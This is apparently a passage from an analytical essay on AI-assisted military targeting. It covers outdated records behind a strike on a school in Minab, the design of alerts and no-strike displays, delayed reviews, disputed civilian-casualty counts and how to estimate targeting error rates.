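The age warning catches every bad record, but only one in 60 of its alerts is real. A commander in a hurry could easily start to treat it as a formality. More than a quarter of the alerts from the second check are real, because it uses information that the old record doesn't contain. The second check could have worked in Minab, where the 2019 note and public sources both conflicted with the official description, but it would miss a new school that no map shows yet.

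The alerts that CNN's sources describe resemble the first kind. The number of other targets that carried them isn't public. If nearly all did, the alert on this site added little to what commanders already knew about their database, but if only a few did, ignoring it is much harder to defend. Either way, the system had signalled that it might be wrong, so better self-assessment alone would not have been enough.

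Maven's display may also have given operators false reassurance. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* describes a map that outlines potential targets in yellow, and schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. The map can show a school in blue only if someone has recorded it as a school. An operator who sees no blue outline may therefore think the area has no protected sites, when it could contain one that nobody recorded.

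The software could instead block a strike until someone has re-verified any record over a certain age. Like the fixed limits in run-time assurance, this block wouldn't depend on the system detecting its own mistake. A named officer could override it in an emergency but would have to record why. The block would delay strikes on the first day of a war, when surprise is valuable, but most of the checking could happen months earlier. It would also need a safeguard against people confirming records without looking at them.

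### Missing counts and hindsight

Secrecy has kept the lessons of Minab from people inside the military as well as from the public. By early July, Central Command had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows such a strike, according to CNN's reporting in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. A general from outside the command ran a separate investigation and submitted findings in April, but Central Command restricted information from the interviews to a few officers. One source said the two reviews couldn't run at the same time. But commanders were still launching strikes and could have used what the interviews revealed about old records.

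Delay also makes it hard to connect harm with a tool. A US strike in Iraq in early 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car. A Central Command official had said that the military was using computer vision to identify possible threats during that period. In late 2024, the military first accepted that the strike had probably killed civilians, and it confirmed a man's death the following July, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. Airwars describes this as the first time any military has acknowledged civilian harm from an AI-assisted strike. But the admission doesn't show whether AI had found the car, or whether the system had flagged any uncertainty.

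Who counts civilian deaths can affect the total more than any use of AI does. For all US actions in Somalia since 2007, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates between 91 and 167 civilian deaths, while US forces had confirmed five. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, which can be wrong, and the military often lacks access to the places it has bombed. US Africa Command stopped publishing its casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). The gap between the two counts may therefore soon be impossible to measure.

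An error rate also needs a denominator, the total number of cases in which the error could have happened. The UN mission found likely war crimes in two strikes in Iran, on the Minab school and on a sports centre in Lamerd. Dividing two by 13,000 targets gives about 0.015%, but this doesn't estimate how often the targeting process was wrong, because some errors may never be noticed. For example, a missile might destroy an empty warehouse because of an old record. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents in Afghanistan, which found that misidentification caused half of all incidents of civilian harm. That figure covers only strikes already known to have harmed civilians, so it doesn't give the error rate for all strikes.

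Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. The 2019 note about Minab now seems decisive, but analysts may have written thousands of others about sites that turned out to be military after all. Even old cases remain disputed, so writers can use the same accident to argue for less automation or for more. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor cites investigations that blamed an overwhelmed crew, while Crootof blames automation bias, because the ship's combat system had labelled the airliner as a fighter and the crew believed it despite contrary data.

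Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Checking a random sample of targets would let reviewers estimate the error rate, which they can't do from accident inquiries. If they checked 300 randomly chosen targets from the 13,000 in Iran and found six that were not what the records described, the true error rate would probably be between about 0.7% and 4.3%, or roughly 100 to 560 targets. If they also recorded which targets had carried a warning, they could work out how often the warnings were right and how many bad records had no warning.
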